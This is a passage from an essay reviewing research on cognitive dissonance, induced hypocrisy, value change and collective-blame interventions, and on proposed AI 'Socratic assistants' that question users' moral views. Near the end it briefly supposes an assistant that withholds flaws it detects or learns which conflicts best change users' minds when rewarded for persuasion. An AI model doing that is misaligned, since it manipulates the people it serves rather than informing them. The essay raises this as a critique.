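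Self-perception could explain why opinions moved, but not why the students felt uncomfortable. Another possibility is self-persuasion, as the students had just spent several minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees and may have found some of them good. Vaidis and colleagues can't rule this out, and it seems at least as likely as dissonance, since it doesn't depend on discomfort. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers is more favourable to dissonance theory and says that the essay effect tends to support its core hypothesis.

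### The critics and the reply

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students who were told to write still felt moderately free. If so, both groups may have experienced dissonance, and comparing them would show nothing. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free the students said they felt. Students who argued against their own view moved towards the position they had argued for only if they reported a high degree of choice.

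In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that nine earlier studies had reported even more felt freedom in the low-choice group, and that the researchers had still interpreted those results as support for the theory. They also pointed out that the reanalysis is correlational. A student who hates the idea of higher fees may feel less free while defending them and may also be harder to persuade, so feeling free need not be what changes people's minds.

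The Harmon-Joneses suggested other explanations, including pandemic precautions, overly long essays and a filler task at the start. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if a short task beforehand is enough to remove the effect, dissonance should be rare in daily life, where people are nearly always busy with something.

The critics could still be right that choice matters once people feel truly forced. Theorists disagree about whether the effect of choice grows steadily or appears only past some threshold. But the students who got the reminder felt two points freer on a nine-point scale, so a strong, steady effect would have shown up in the results.

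The older evidence is too weak to settle the matter. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 earlier studies of this kind, with a median of 13.5 people per group. None had a preregistered analysis plan. Detecting a typical effect in social psychology four times out of five takes about 86 people per group, and none of the studies had that many. Sleegers and colleagues don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one way of producing dissonance.

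### Induced hypocrisy

Another way of producing dissonance looks much more like Socratic questioning. Researchers first get people to state or recognise a standard they already accept, such as that everyone should help protect the environment. They then ask them to recall times they failed to meet it. Researchers expect the contrast to make people uncomfortable, and expect them to reduce the discomfort by behaving better.

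*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) combined 29 published and 9 unpublished studies. The procedure increased both people's intentions to act on the standard and their behaviour. The average correlation with intentions was 0.35, across 19 results and 1,127 people. Too few studies had measured discomfort to show whether the procedure causes any. The analysis also found that recalling failures could be enough without the first step. A later comparison, *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?* (Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the first step does help. Effects were moderate in studies that made the standard prominent and weak or non-significant in the others.

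Even when people feel bad, they may not change. Bosone, Chevrier and Zenasni (2022), in *Consistent or inconsistent?*, had 222 people read a text about carbon emissions and each person's responsibility for them. One group then rated how often they had failed to do six environmentally friendly things in the past month. Their negative emotions averaged 2.66 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.93 for people who only read the text. Yet both groups had the same average intention to do better, 5.39 out of 7. The group that rated their failures was more inclined to say that changing their lives was unnecessary.

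Participants in that study only read the standard and never had to state it, so the first step may have been too weak. Still, the result fits Festinger's theory quite well, because dissonance is supposed to make people change *something*, and deciding that the problem isn't so serious is usually easier than giving up the car.

### The same pressures in a Socratic conversation

A questioner who opens with "Do you agree that it's wrong to make animals suffer needlessly?" will nearly always get a yes. If the next question is "When did you last eat pork?", the conversation has followed the two steps of induced hypocrisy. Researchers who use that procedure choose a standard they expect people to keep and hope that the behaviour will change. The wide-scope requirement doesn't specify which should change. The user could also decide that they agreed to the principle too quickly, or that it doesn't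 apply to the pork they buy. Asking the user to endorse the principle at length, and with feeling, may make those answers harder to give without adding any support for the principle.

Small steps are harder to judge because an elenchus needs them. The questioner can't show that D, P and S conflict without getting an answer on each. But Isenberg and Brauer also describe a "four walls" technique, in which answering "yes" to a series of questions makes people more likely to agree to what comes next. One can check for this by asking which answers the argument uses. If the questioner starts with "Do you like animals?" and "Would you call yourself a kind person?" and the argument never relies on the answers, those questions serve only to make the person more likely to agree.

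Reminders of past statements also have two uses. According to Isenberg and Brauer, people are more likely to comply with a request when someone reminds them of an earlier commitment that fits it. But a questioner also has to remind the user of D and S to show that they conflict, and can do so fairly by adding "Do you still think that?" Saying "But you told me you cared about animals" makes taking back the answer feel like a personal failure.

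Asking for arguments may have a stronger effect than any of these. A user who lists reasons why pigs deserve the same treatment as dogs, at the questioner's request, is doing much the same thing as the students who argued for higher fees. The reasons may be good, and the user may be right to find them convincing, but they all support one side. A fair questioner would also ask for reasons on the other side.

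Telling users that the decision is theirs does not remove the pressure. Isenberg and Brauer list this among the ways to increase compliance with small requests, since people who feel they chose freely hold themselves to the choice. In the 2024 replication, reminding people that the choice was theirs had no effect on their opinions.

### How to tell pressure from reasons

Commitments tend to bind people more when they are public, active and hard to undo, but these features are not evidence that the commitment was right. Whether a user says S alone or in front of thirty colleagues has no effect on how similar pigs are to dogs. One way to test for this pressure is to keep the argument the same, change only the commitment, and see whether the conclusions change.

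Suppose 200 people hold D, P and S, and all of them read the same comparison of dogs and pigs. Before reading it, half give their answers under their own names in a group chat, and the other half give theirs privately. If 45 of the 100 people in the group chat then give up P, and only 35 of the others do, the best estimate is that publicity produced the extra ten. Nobody could tell which ten people those were, and each of them might sincerely cite the argument as their reason.

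The test can also keep the commitment the same and change the reasons. Suppose the questioner mentions a good reason to doubt S. People who are following the argument should become more willing to take S back. If those who answered privately do and those who answered in the group chat don't, the public commitment is stopping people from responding to a reason.

Effort complicates the test because writing a paragraph in defence of S is a more effortful commitment than ticking a box, but may also lead the writer to better reasons. Testers should therefore have both groups write the paragraph and vary only who will read it. Publicity can also matter legitimately, for example when other people have made plans because of a promise, but a user who says "I suppose not" about dogs and pigs has made no promise.

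An earlier statement can also be some evidence. If a user accepted S last year after thinking hard about it, that is a reason to take S seriously today. The strength of that reason depends on how carefully they thought, not on how embarrassing it would be to back down.

Showing D, P and S side by side may weaken order effects. It can also reduce this pressure if the questioner tells the user that they may withdraw any of the three without explaining why. If the user still gives up P, commitment is less likely to be the reason.

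The feeling of conflict should be treated differently, because it may be part of how people notice an inconsistency, as Campbell and Kumar argue. A questioner may cause some discomfort just by pointing out the conflict. Adding to that discomfort, for instance by calling the user a hypocrite, gives them no further information about which view is false.

### Are these pressures strong?

The evidence doesn't support "powerfully" as a general description. The foot-in-the-door effect for prosocial requests is only slightly above the middle of the range for published effects in social psychology, and the average may leave out weak results. The essay effect in the 2024 replication is more trustworthy but smaller. A randomly chosen student who had freely argued for higher fees would favour them more than a randomly chosen student who had written a neutral essay about 57 per cent of the time, compared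 with 50 per cent by chance.

Induced hypocrisy has the largest average effect of the three, but the estimate for intentions comes from studies with about 60 people each. The evidence that discomfort drives the change is weaker. In the largest dissonance experiment, discomfort didn't explain the change in opinion, and in the 2022 study, the people who felt worse didn't intend to do more than those who had only read the text.

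These studies measured whether people let strangers into their house, opposed a fee increase a little less or intended to recycle. None measured the outcome of a moral conversation, such as deciding that eating pigs is wrong. People may hold their moral convictions more firmly than their views on tuition, or they may never have thought about S before. In the second case, even weak pressure could decide the outcome, because someone who finds P and S about equally plausible needs little pressure to give up one of them.

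## What people do when shown an inconsistency in their own values

In some experiments, psychologists confront people with an apparent conflict among their own values or moral judgments and measure what changes, sometimes more than a year later. These experiments are closer to a Socratic conversation than the studies of yard signs and tuition fees are. People often change, but the researchers nearly always chose the conflict and usually had a good idea beforehand which view would change.

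### Rokeach's message about freedom and equality

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach began this research at Michigan State University in 1966. Other psychologists were creating inconsistencies in the laboratory, for example by getting people to act against their opinions. Rokeach wanted to make people aware of inconsistencies they already had without realising it. McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, describes his most extensive experiment, which went roughly as follows:

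1. Each student ranked 18 values, such as freedom, equality and a world at peace, in order of importance.
2. The student guessed how Michigan State students ranked them on average, and then saw the real averages for 298 students. Freedom came first and equality eleventh.
3. The experimenter commented that students apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's.
4. The student said whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and whether they were involved in it.
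5. A second table showed that students who had taken part in the movement ranked equality fifth. Sympathisers who had not taken part ranked it eleventh, and students who didn't sympathise ranked it seventeenth.
6. The experimenter suggested that opponents of civil rights might really be saying that they cared about their own freedom and were indifferent to other people's.
7. The student compared their own rankings with the tables, and said whether they were satisfied with each one.

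A control group only ranked the values. Rokeach tested both groups again after three weeks, after three to five months, and after 15 to 17 months. The students who had heard the message generally ranked both freedom and equality higher than before, and the control group showed no similar change. At the two later tests, the attitudes on race of the students who had heard the message had also moved further towards equality than the control group's. Over periods of up to 21 months, these students were more likely to take actions such as joining the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

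These are remarkably long effects for one brief session. But the students had not contradicted themselves. Someone can rank freedom first and equality eleventh and still want freedom for everybody, and in a list of 18 values something has to come eleventh. To get a conflict, one needs three claims:

- I care about other people's freedom as well as my own.
- I rank equality far below freedom.
- Anyone who ranks equality far below freedom cares only about their own freedom.

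The first claim comes from the student's view of himself and the second from his ranking, but the third is the experimenter's interpretation. In an elenchus, the questioner would have needed the student to agree to that interpretation, but Rokeach's experimenter presented it as what the tables meant. A student could reasonably have answered that he put freedom first because he wanted it for everyone.

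Rokeach defined inconsistency as a clash between a person's idea of himself and what he finds himself doing, not between two beliefs. The person feels this clash as dissatisfaction with himself. This fits the experiment better than "contradiction" does, because the student hears something unflattering about himself from a person in authority and changes his ranking, but keeps his flattering view of himself. McLellan wrote that the experimenter's role is to act "as an agent for the society" by stating what society expects of people's values.

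The rankings may also have been easy to change. Many people found the task very difficult and often felt sure they had ordered the values more or less at random. A student who had put equality eleventh arbitrarily had little reason to defend that ranking.

### Which parts of the message mattered

McLellan tested parts of the message separately in an experiment with 300 student volunteers, measuring their values three weeks before the session and four weeks after it. One group got the whole message. Another saw the tables but had to write their own interpretation. A third heard an interpretation of their own rankings without learning how other students had ranked the values. Neither reduced version significantly changed how students valued equality or freedom.

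The version without the experimenter's interpretation failed, which is the more revealing result. If the tables had exposed a contradiction, at least some students should have found it for themselves. McLellan argues that people defend themselves against noticing contradictions, so someone has to point them out. But there may have been no contradiction to find. Either way, when left to reason on their own, the students as a group did not reach the experimenter's interpretation.

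In an earlier experiment by Rokeach and McLellan, students who did not rank their own values during the session changed as much as those who heard the full message.

The subject of the message mattered too. Another Michigan State experiment, in 1972, replaced civil rights with labour unions and freedom with happiness, using real figures that showed a similar pattern. This version had no significant effect on any value or attitude. A version that kept civil rights and replaced only freedom led students to value equality more over the next six weeks, though their attitudes to civil rights didn't improve. If pointing out an inconsistency were enough, the labour union version should have worked as well. Students may have felt selfish when the subject was civil rights, but not when it was unions.

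A rival explanation is that students copied a group they admired. They probably did not copy Michigan State students as a whole, who ranked equality only eleventh, but they could have copied the civil rights activists, who ranked it fifth. In *Group Influence and Cognitive Consistency as Determinants of Value Change*, Paris (1980) tested this by showing some students only the rankings of a group they might identify with. These students did not raise their ranking of equality significantly more than the control group did, which counts against the explanation.

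But Paris also ran a near-exact copy of Rokeach's procedure, and it did no better. The only message that significantly raised students' ranking of equality suggested an inconsistency between their values and their view of themselves, without using anybody else's rankings. A very similar version had failed for McLellan. Even in Paris's successful group, the effect on behaviour was not significant. Because the two doctoral theses conflict, it is hard to say which part of Rokeach's message produced its effect, or how reliably the whole message works.

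### Whether values move in only one direction

Rokeach's theory predicts that people will change their values only in a direction that fits how they see themselves. If so, a questioner could not use this method to push people's values in any direction he liked. Grube (1976), in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, tested the prediction on students who had ranked equality between 13th and 18th. Grube expected the low ranking to conflict with how some students saw themselves and to fit how others saw themselves. Five weeks after the message, equality had risen significantly only among the students for whom Grube expected a conflict.

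This is good evidence that the message doesn't work on everyone, but weaker evidence that values can move only one way, because Grube's message was always meant to raise equality's ranking. A direct test would be to tell students who rank equality first that they are apparently willing to sacrifice other people's freedom to make everyone the same. Many of those students probably see themselves as supporters of freedom too, so they might well rank equality lower afterward.

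McLellan describes an experiment in which a researcher named Waddell tried to make Black students at a southern university more militant. Waddell told them that students who ranked "a world at peace" first cared more about peace than about the oppression of Black people. Immediately afterwards, the students ranked peace and "black value system" differently from the control group, but the difference was gone three and six weeks later, and their attitudes never changed. McLellan suggests that the message gave the students no reason to be dissatisfied with themselves because they had never thought of themselves as opposed to peace.

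That explanation may be right, but almost any result can fit it without a separate measure of how people see themselves, which McLellan admits this research did not yet have. When the message fails, a supporter of the theory can say that the experimenter misjudged how people see themselves. McLellan also applies the theory to a success that looks like ordinary persuasion. In a 1972 experiment, a speech by a well-known psychologist led students to rank "a world of beauty" higher, and those retested a month later still did. McLellan argues that the speech worked by making them dissatisfied with themselves.

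Waddell's experiment shows the danger of measuring people only once, straight after a conversation, because the students may have given the answers they thought the experimenter wanted.

### The collective-blame studies

Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018), in *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, studied an inconsistency that is easier to recognise. Many Americans blame Muslims in general for terrorist attacks by Muslims but don't blame white people in general for massacres by white supremacists. Holding a whole group responsible for what a few of its members did is called collective blame.

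The researchers first showed 1,765 non-Muslim Americans one of eight videos that might reduce hostility to Muslims, a video by a critic of Islam, or nothing. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible Muslims in general were for the 2016 attack on Brussels airport. People who saw no video averaged about 30. Five of the eight videos made no detectable difference, and two came close to a significant reduction. The only one that clearly reduced blame was an interview in which a Muslim American woman pointed out that people don't blame all Christians for Christian extremists. People who saw it averaged 21.

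The critic's video raised the average to 40. When the researchers repeated the key comparisons with 582 people, they again got averages of roughly 20, 30 and 40. A short clip exposing a double standard and a short clip attacking Muslims thus moved separate groups about ten points in opposite directions. The size of a change is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the argument that caused it.

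An interview contains much besides an argument, including a likeable speaker. To isolate the inconsistency, the researchers turned it into a series of questions, which they called a Socratic exercise. Participants read about three mass killings by white men who had acted in the name of their white identity, such as Dylann Roof, who shot nine Black worshippers in a church in 2015. The questions then moved from white people to Muslims:

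| Question | Average answer (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| How responsible are you for the killings by white men? | 9.7 |
| How responsible are white Americans for them? | 9.7 |
| How responsible are individual Muslims, such as a bank teller in Jordan, for an attack by Muslim extremists? | 8.7 |
| How responsible are Muslims in general for the 2015 Paris attacks? | 17.8 |
| The question about Paris, put to people who had skipped the others | 35.5 |

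The exercise halved collective blame, and people who did it were also less likely to sign petitions against Muslims. Reminding people that Americans had once opposed taking in Jewish refugees made no measurable difference, and neither did correcting their exaggerated guesses about how much violence Muslims commit. In a second experiment with 585 people, the average blame score was 11.7 after the questions and 34.1 without them. Effects on broader attitudes were much smaller. Prejudice, for example, fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the second experiment and did not fall significantly in the first.

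The questions had a larger effect than the video, though the two were tested in separate experiments. Bruneau and colleagues think the questions may have worked better because they were gentle. Some of the failed videos also exposed a double standard, but they did so by confronting or embarrassing someone on camera. The researchers cite earlier studies in which people recalled wasting water. In one, participants used less water afterwards, and in another, they decided that water-saving policies mattered less.

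### The Spanish follow-ups

All the American measurements came immediately after the video or the questions. Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola (2020) followed people in Spain for a year in a preregistered study, *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims*. Participants rated how responsible they and white Europeans were for attacks such as Anders Breivik's murder of 77 people in Norway. They then read about the Paris attacks and about Fatima Wahid, a Muslim woman who owned a bakery in Paris, and rated how responsible she and others like her were for those attacks.

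*Simple “hypocrisy intervention” reduces collective blaming of Muslims for extremism* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that collective blame averaged 16 after these questions, compared with around 44 in the control group. *A simple intervention enduringly reduces anti-Muslim sentiment* (Berger, 2019) reports 10 and about 40, though the 10 may be people's answer about Wahid and others like her. In both accounts, the immediate difference was about 30 points.

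A month later, the people who had answered the questions still blamed Muslims significantly less. By then, Muslim extremists had carried out a large attack in Spain itself, and these participants blamed Muslims less for that as well. This is the study's most impressive result, because nobody had asked them about that attack before, so they could not repeat an old answer. The evidence at one year is less clear, since the researchers report that the effects persisted but Reynolds describes the difference in collective blame as a trend. The researchers also found benefits in a second study.

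The questions had the strongest effect on people with a high preference for consistency, a trait that also predicts who responds to foot-in-the-door requests. This makes it more likely that consistency, and not just sympathy for a Parisian baker, explains the result, but it doesn't show how consistency worked. People who score high on the trait may be good at following an argument from one case to another, or they may simply hate looking like hypocrites.

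Universidad de Granada's *Científicas demuestran que una breve intervención psicológica reduce la hostilidad* (2019) suggests that one reason is discomfort, either at being inconsistent or at appearing so to others. But the American researchers had pointed out that their questions let people avoid this discomfort, because participants never said how much they blamed Muslims in general before the comparison and so had nothing to take back. The researchers warned that asking for that opinion first might make people feel trapped. An elenchus asks for it first, so these studies may overestimate how readily people change their views when a questioner shows that they have contradicted themselves.

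### Why people blamed Muslims less and not white people more

A person who blames Muslims more than white people can resolve the inconsistency by blaming Muslims less or white people more. On average, participants blamed Muslims less. Bruneau told Berger that this is "a very easy way to resolve" the inconsistency. Otherwise, white participants would have had to accept some responsibility for what Dylann Roof did.

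The order of the questions also favoured that answer. Participants had already said that white people were hardly responsible when they reached the question about Muslims in general, so their answer about Muslims was the only one they could still change. In the 1947 survey about unions and businesses, the first answer raised or lowered the second, depending on which question came first. Asking about Muslims first and white people second would test for this effect. If blame of white people then rose to about 35, order would explain most of the result.

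It probably would not rise that far, because participants also had a good reason for their answers. They knew they had nothing to do with Roof's killings, and sharing a race with him didn't change that. If sharing a race with a murderer doesn't make someone responsible, it is hard to see why sharing a religion with one should. Most people who lowered their blame of Muslims therefore probably ended up closer to the truth. But that answer was also the easiest one and the one the order favoured, so we can't tell from the experiments why people gave it. Researchers could learn more by varying the order and asking about two groups that participants don't belong to.

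The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they saw a relevant difference between the cases, and the sliding scale gave them no room to explain one. Someone who holds white Americans partly responsible for white supremacist violence, perhaps for tolerating it, might have to blame Muslims more to be consistent. The researchers wanted to reduce hostility, and they chose a conflict that few people would resolve that way.

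A lower rating does not necessarily mean a changed belief. Alam and Gill (2026) argue in *Partisan Animosity as Blame* that blame is a hostile attitude, not just a dispassionate judgment. If so, participants may have become less hostile, or come to feel that people who excuse their own group have no right to condemn another, without changing their minds about who is responsible.

### One counterexample against a principle

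Rokeach's conflict depended on what a ranking means, and the collective-blame conflict depends on whether two groups are alike, but a universal principle can conflict more directly with a judgment about a case. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) studied the utilitarian principle that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. Participants strongly endorsed this principle, but an overwhelming majority also judged that following it would be inappropriate in a particular dilemma. In a familiar dilemma of this type, a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy person for the organs.

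After considering the dilemma, participants kept their verdict on the case but revised their belief in the principle, and the revision lasted for several hours. This fits Lerner and Leslie's suggestion that people often agree to "always" when they mean "usually". Some participants may have been correcting a statement they had never fully believed, which is reasonable and doesn't require much pressure.

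This result does not show that people generally keep their verdicts and revise their principles, because the researchers picked a case on which nearly everyone has a firm opinion. A questioner who wanted people to become more utilitarian could start with a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Most people would divert it, and the questioner could then ask why they won't let the surgeon save five. People might still refuse, but the questioner would have made the principle more appealing before testing it. In a less shocking case than the surgeon's, such as whether to give money to relieve a distant famine, people might change their verdict instead.

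### What changes when people study the arguments for months

Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, studied people who had much more time to think. They followed 137 Princeton students through an introductory moral philosophy course and compared them with 62 students who weren't taking it. At the start and end of the semester, the students rated how acceptable they found practices such as eating meat, abortion and the death penalty. They also rated how much each judgment rested on intuition or emotion, and how much on deliberation.

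Across the 12 practices the course covered, the philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more than the control group's on a seven-point scale. The philosophy students were also more likely to switch sides. The course presented arguments for and against each practice, and the researchers measured how far views moved in either direction. Of these experiments, this one gives students the most freedom to decide which of their conflicting views to revise.

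The philosophy students came to rely more on deliberation and less on intuition, but only relying less on intuition was associated with changed views. Relying more on deliberation was associated with greater confidence. Students whose judgments had relied most on intuition changed their views the most when they stopped trusting it. Oktar and colleagues conclude that reasons can change people's moral views mainly by giving them grounds to doubt their intuitions.

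This plausibly describes what happens to someone who has always felt that eating pigs is fine and then can't say why pigs differ from dogs. But the evidence for it is a correlation between students' reports about their own thinking. Students also chose whether to take the course, although the two groups started out with similar views and attitudes. The researchers tested the mechanism experimentally by asking a random half of the philosophy students to reflect each week on how intuition can bias people. These reflections had little or no measurable effect, perhaps because the study was too small.

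In both the Princeton study and the study of the utilitarian principle, people may have given up something that had seemed obvious once they met a good reason to doubt it. The results seem to conflict because, in the second study, people rejected a principle in favor of a verdict that most people would call intuitive. But people can accept a principle on intuition too. "Save as many lives as possible" sounds right until they consider the surgeon case.

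### How much moral judgments change anyway

Some people will judge the same moral case differently next month even if nobody questions them in between. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that researchers have rather neglected this possibility. Related work at Duke University found that when moral judgments changed over time, reasons could not easily explain the change.

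When college students ranked Rokeach's 18 values twice, the typical correlation between a student's two rankings was between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the group, where 1 means an identical order. Individual correlations ranged from above 0.90 to below −0.30, and students with negative correlations produced a second ranking closer to the reverse of the first than to a copy of it.

A control group lets researchers subtract this drift from the average change, which is why the Princeton and Spanish studies are more informative than a chatbot's record of users who changed their minds. A control group can't show whether a particular person changed because of the questions. Drift also creates false contradictions. Suppose someone says that eating dogs is wrong, that eating pigs is permissible and that no difference between the animals matters, and each answer independently has a 10 per cent chance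 of being reversed a week later. Then about 26 per cent of people who gave these inconsistent answers would give consistent ones a week later without any help.

A questioner who points out the conflict in the meantime could easily conclude, wrongly, that doing so caused those changes. Asking all three questions again on another day, before mentioning any conflict, would distinguish people who hold all three views from people who happened to give those answers once.

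## Designs for AI systems that question people's moral views

The researchers who studied collective blame asked everyone the same prewritten questions. An AI system makes up its questions during the conversation, so its designers have to decide what it should know about a user, what it should look for in the answers, and what it should do when answers conflict. For example, the user might again think that eating dogs is wrong (D), that eating pigs is permissible (P), and that no difference between the animals matters (S).

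### The case against machines that give verdicts

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose an assistant that asks questions, and they begin by arguing against systems that supply answers. The simplest such system would tell people what to do. Its designers would have to pick a moral theory, though people disagree about which one is right, and a programming error could make it give bad orders. It would also hold people to the moral views of the time it was designed, so a machine from the nineteenth century would have passed on that century's views about slavery and women. People who obeyed it would get no practice in judging for themselves.

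Lara and Deckers also think that no computer can make a moral judgment. In their example, Geoff, who grew up eating mussels, finds unknown animals on a beach that look just like them. If the animals spoke to him as he was about to boil them, he might be touched and change his mind. A computer would go on treating them as mussels, because someone had fixed its criteria beforehand. This part of the argument is out of date, since a current language model would notice that the animals had spoken. But they are still right that someone who denies that consistency is good makes no logical error, so a machine prioritizes consistency because its designers built it that way. The same is true of a Socratic assistant.

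Other designs start from the user's own values. In one, by Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, the user ranks values from a list and the system recommends whatever fits the ranking. In another, by Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu, the user picks a ready-made version of the system, such as one designed by Catholic experts. Lara and Deckers object that the user can then only accept or reject the advice, and that nothing prompts them to reconsider their initial values. The system would tell someone who ranks custom above animal welfare that eating pork is fine, and that person might never have to compare eating pigs with eating dogs.

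### What the Socratic assistant asks

Their own assistant takes in the user's first answer to a moral problem. It can also draw on databases about science, language and ethics, and on sensors that monitor the user's body and surroundings. It then questions the answer, and the user decides what to do. Lara and Deckers give it six functions:

| What the assistant checks or helps with | A question of this kind about pork |
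|---|---|
| Facts | What is your evidence that farmed pigs don't suffer? |
| Concepts | What do you mean by "companion"? |
| Logic | Do you see that these answers contradict each other? |
| Ethical plausibility | Do you know that most people disagree with you, and what the main theories say? |
| The user's condition | Have you slept enough to decide this now? |
| Carrying out the decision | Which meals would you change first? |

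The check on logic would catch D, P and S, but it would also challenge views that don't contradict each other. Suppose a user defends one action because it makes everybody happier, and another because it respects a person, regardless of its effect on happiness. The assistant would ask for a "meta-criterion" to reconcile the two. But the user may think that happiness and respect both matter and that neither always outweighs the other. The claim that morality needs one ultimate criterion is a contested moral theory, and the assistant would present it as a requirement of good reasoning.

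The plausibility check also favours the common view, even though Lara and Deckers say that the assistant should not favour common sense. They want it only to make users aware of the common view so that they think harder when they depart from it, but this means that only dissenters are prompted to think harder. In many countries in 1800, an opponent of slavery would have got this reminder but a slave owner would not.

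Lara and Deckers claim that the assistant increases users' autonomy because it helps them overcome their cognitive limits and leaves them the first and last word. They also expect it to be more persuasive than a human adviser, because people would trust it for lacking human weaknesses, because it could adapt its language to their personality and mood, and because they would be prouder of a decision that felt like their own. With such a partner, they write, "resisting the force of reason will be much more difficult".

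People who are proud of a decision that feels like their own would hold on to it just as firmly after lopsided questioning as after fair questioning. Their firmness would be welcome if the reasons were good and the questions fair, but it doesn't show that the user was in control. It resembles the commitment effects that salespeople use.

### SocrAI and the limits of neutrality

In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) develops the assistant further and calls it SocrAI. He defines autonomy as self-determination, which requires people to identify with their values after thinking about them and to have the confidence and self-control to act on them. He therefore rejects nudges that work by triggering mental shortcuts. He also reports a common definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses someone's reason, either by exploiting the non-rational parts of their psychology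 or by working in ways they can't see.

SocrAI has several safeguards. It has no human or animal form, because people get attached to robots that look like pets or people. It doesn't imitate the user's emotions, which reverses the earlier advice to match the user's mood. The user can pause the conversation at any time and ask where the assistant got its information and why that source deserves trust.

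Lara also wants SocrAI to be neutral between moral values. It would teach people to be logical, clear and accurate, and to imagine how others think and feel, if necessary through virtual reality. He answers the worry that such training is empty by arguing that many moral views fail these tests. Even if many do, others pass. Hare's universalizability test had the same weakness, since a sincere racist could satisfy it.

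SocrAI's standards of good reasoning are fixed, but it learns from experience how best to apply them. Lara suggests, for example, that it might find users become more precise when it follows their arguments to the end without pointing out inaccuracies. Good teachers often do this too, but the assistant would be withholding a flaw it had detected, for a reason the user doesn't know. What it learns depends largely on what its designers reward. Rewarding clearer arguments might teach it to let users finish their arguments, while rewarding it whenever a user changed their mind would teach it which conflicts are most likely to change people's minds.

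Neither design specifies which inconsistencies the assistant should raise. The user chooses the topic, and the assistant looks for faults in the answer. But an answer about pork might conflict with the user's views on dogs, leather, rats and family cooking, and the assistant has no guidance on where to start. The pause button lets a user ask where a claim about pigs' intelligence comes from. It could easily also let them ask why the assistant chose a question and what other inconsistencies it found.

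### Several questioners instead of one

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, think that Lara and Deckers are on the right track but have misunderstood Socrates, who had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". Volkman and Gabriels argue that moral progress has come from people with different points of view criticising each other in conversation and in books, so an AI system should reproduce that whole process.

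Volkman and Gabriels propose AI interlocutors, each trained in a particular moral tradition. One might be a virtual Epictetus (a Stoic philosopher) and another a virtual Confucius, and a single tradition could have several rival versions. They would argue with the user and with each other. The transcript would be like a growing book, with the user as co-author and final editor. Designers could add the interlocutors one at a time. When Volkman and Gabriels wrote, a version of GPT-3 trained on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett was already producing text that experts on Dennett often mistook for his.

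They also doubt that consistency is always good. Killing in self-defence breaks the rule against killing, and Rosa Parks broke the law when she kept her seat on the bus. These examples count against applying rules rigidly, but not against an elenchus, because a good questioner would accept self-defence as a relevant difference.

One way to address selective questioning is to use several questioners with different moral views. Suppose three of them meet the person who holds D, P and S. A utilitarian asks about the suffering of pigs, which challenges P. One from a tradition that values loyalty asks what people owe to animals that have lived with them, which casts doubt on S. A third distrusts custom and asks whether anything besides disgust supports D. This improves on a single questioner that calls itself neutral, because the person now has a reason to examine all three views and knows roughly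 which way each questioner leans.

But somebody has to choose the three traditions. Ten traditions allow 120 different panels of three, each with six possible speaking orders. A blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute describes a small test of how much the panel matters. Six AI characters debated how to allocate scarce ventilators, and then a second panel, with two of the six replaced, debated the same question. A lottery that takes patients' prognosis into account won by four votes to two both times, but with different supporters. The new panel included a legal adviser who thought some options might break British law, and the consequentialist, who had been on the losing side, switched after considering the cost of lawsuits and the loss of public trust. Replacing two members therefore seems to have changed another member's mind, but two debates are too few to show how often it would change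 the result.

Designers also control what the characters say. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a system in which students discuss ethics with three AI characters. The research team agreed in advance on three general ideas that each character should contribute at every stage. The team also tested rates at which the characters would volunteer to speak, from 0.2 to 0.8, and pilot participants found every rate appropriate. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) accurately calls the design of such characters "a controllable pedagogical lever", and the teacher or designer controls it.

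When a system uses a panel of questioners, the designer chooses the panel's members instead of its questions. That choice is easier to inspect, because a user can see from a list of members that no one on it defends farming but would find it very hard to notice a question that nobody asked. Letting users choose their own panel would take the decision away from the designer, but many would probably pick members they already agree with.

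### Outside influence and missing reasons

O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, consider a wider range of systems, including one that finds conflicts within a user's moral beliefs. They argue that no such system can be entirely personal. Even if it takes in all of a user's values, other people have designed, built and marketed it, and their decisions affect how it guides the user. For example, it has to present options in some order, and the order affects judgment. A user who can stop at any time may still have no way to work out how those decisions influenced them. A company with an agenda could use this influence deliberately.

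The objection applies even to Lara's neutral assistant, because someone has to decide how it searches for faults. It applies to human teachers as well, but a student can ask other people about a teacher's views, while the user of an AI system may not know who decided how it searches for faults.

O'Neill and colleagues also worry that users will adopt beliefs without adequate reasons. Their example is Flora, who is wondering whether to eat the chicken her grandmother has lovingly cooked. Suppose eating it is right, but she does so only because her assistant recommends it. If she doesn't understand that accepting the meal shows respect, her act may have less moral worth, and she will be no better at judging the next case.

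They think the problem arises most directly when a system gives advice, and that it disappears if the user acquires the reasons during the conversation. Socratic questions are supposed to help the user do that, but they can fail. A user who gives up P because the assistant found a contradiction may understand that D, P and S conflict without knowing why P was the one to drop. One could check by asking the user a week later, without the assistant's help, why they trusted D more than P.

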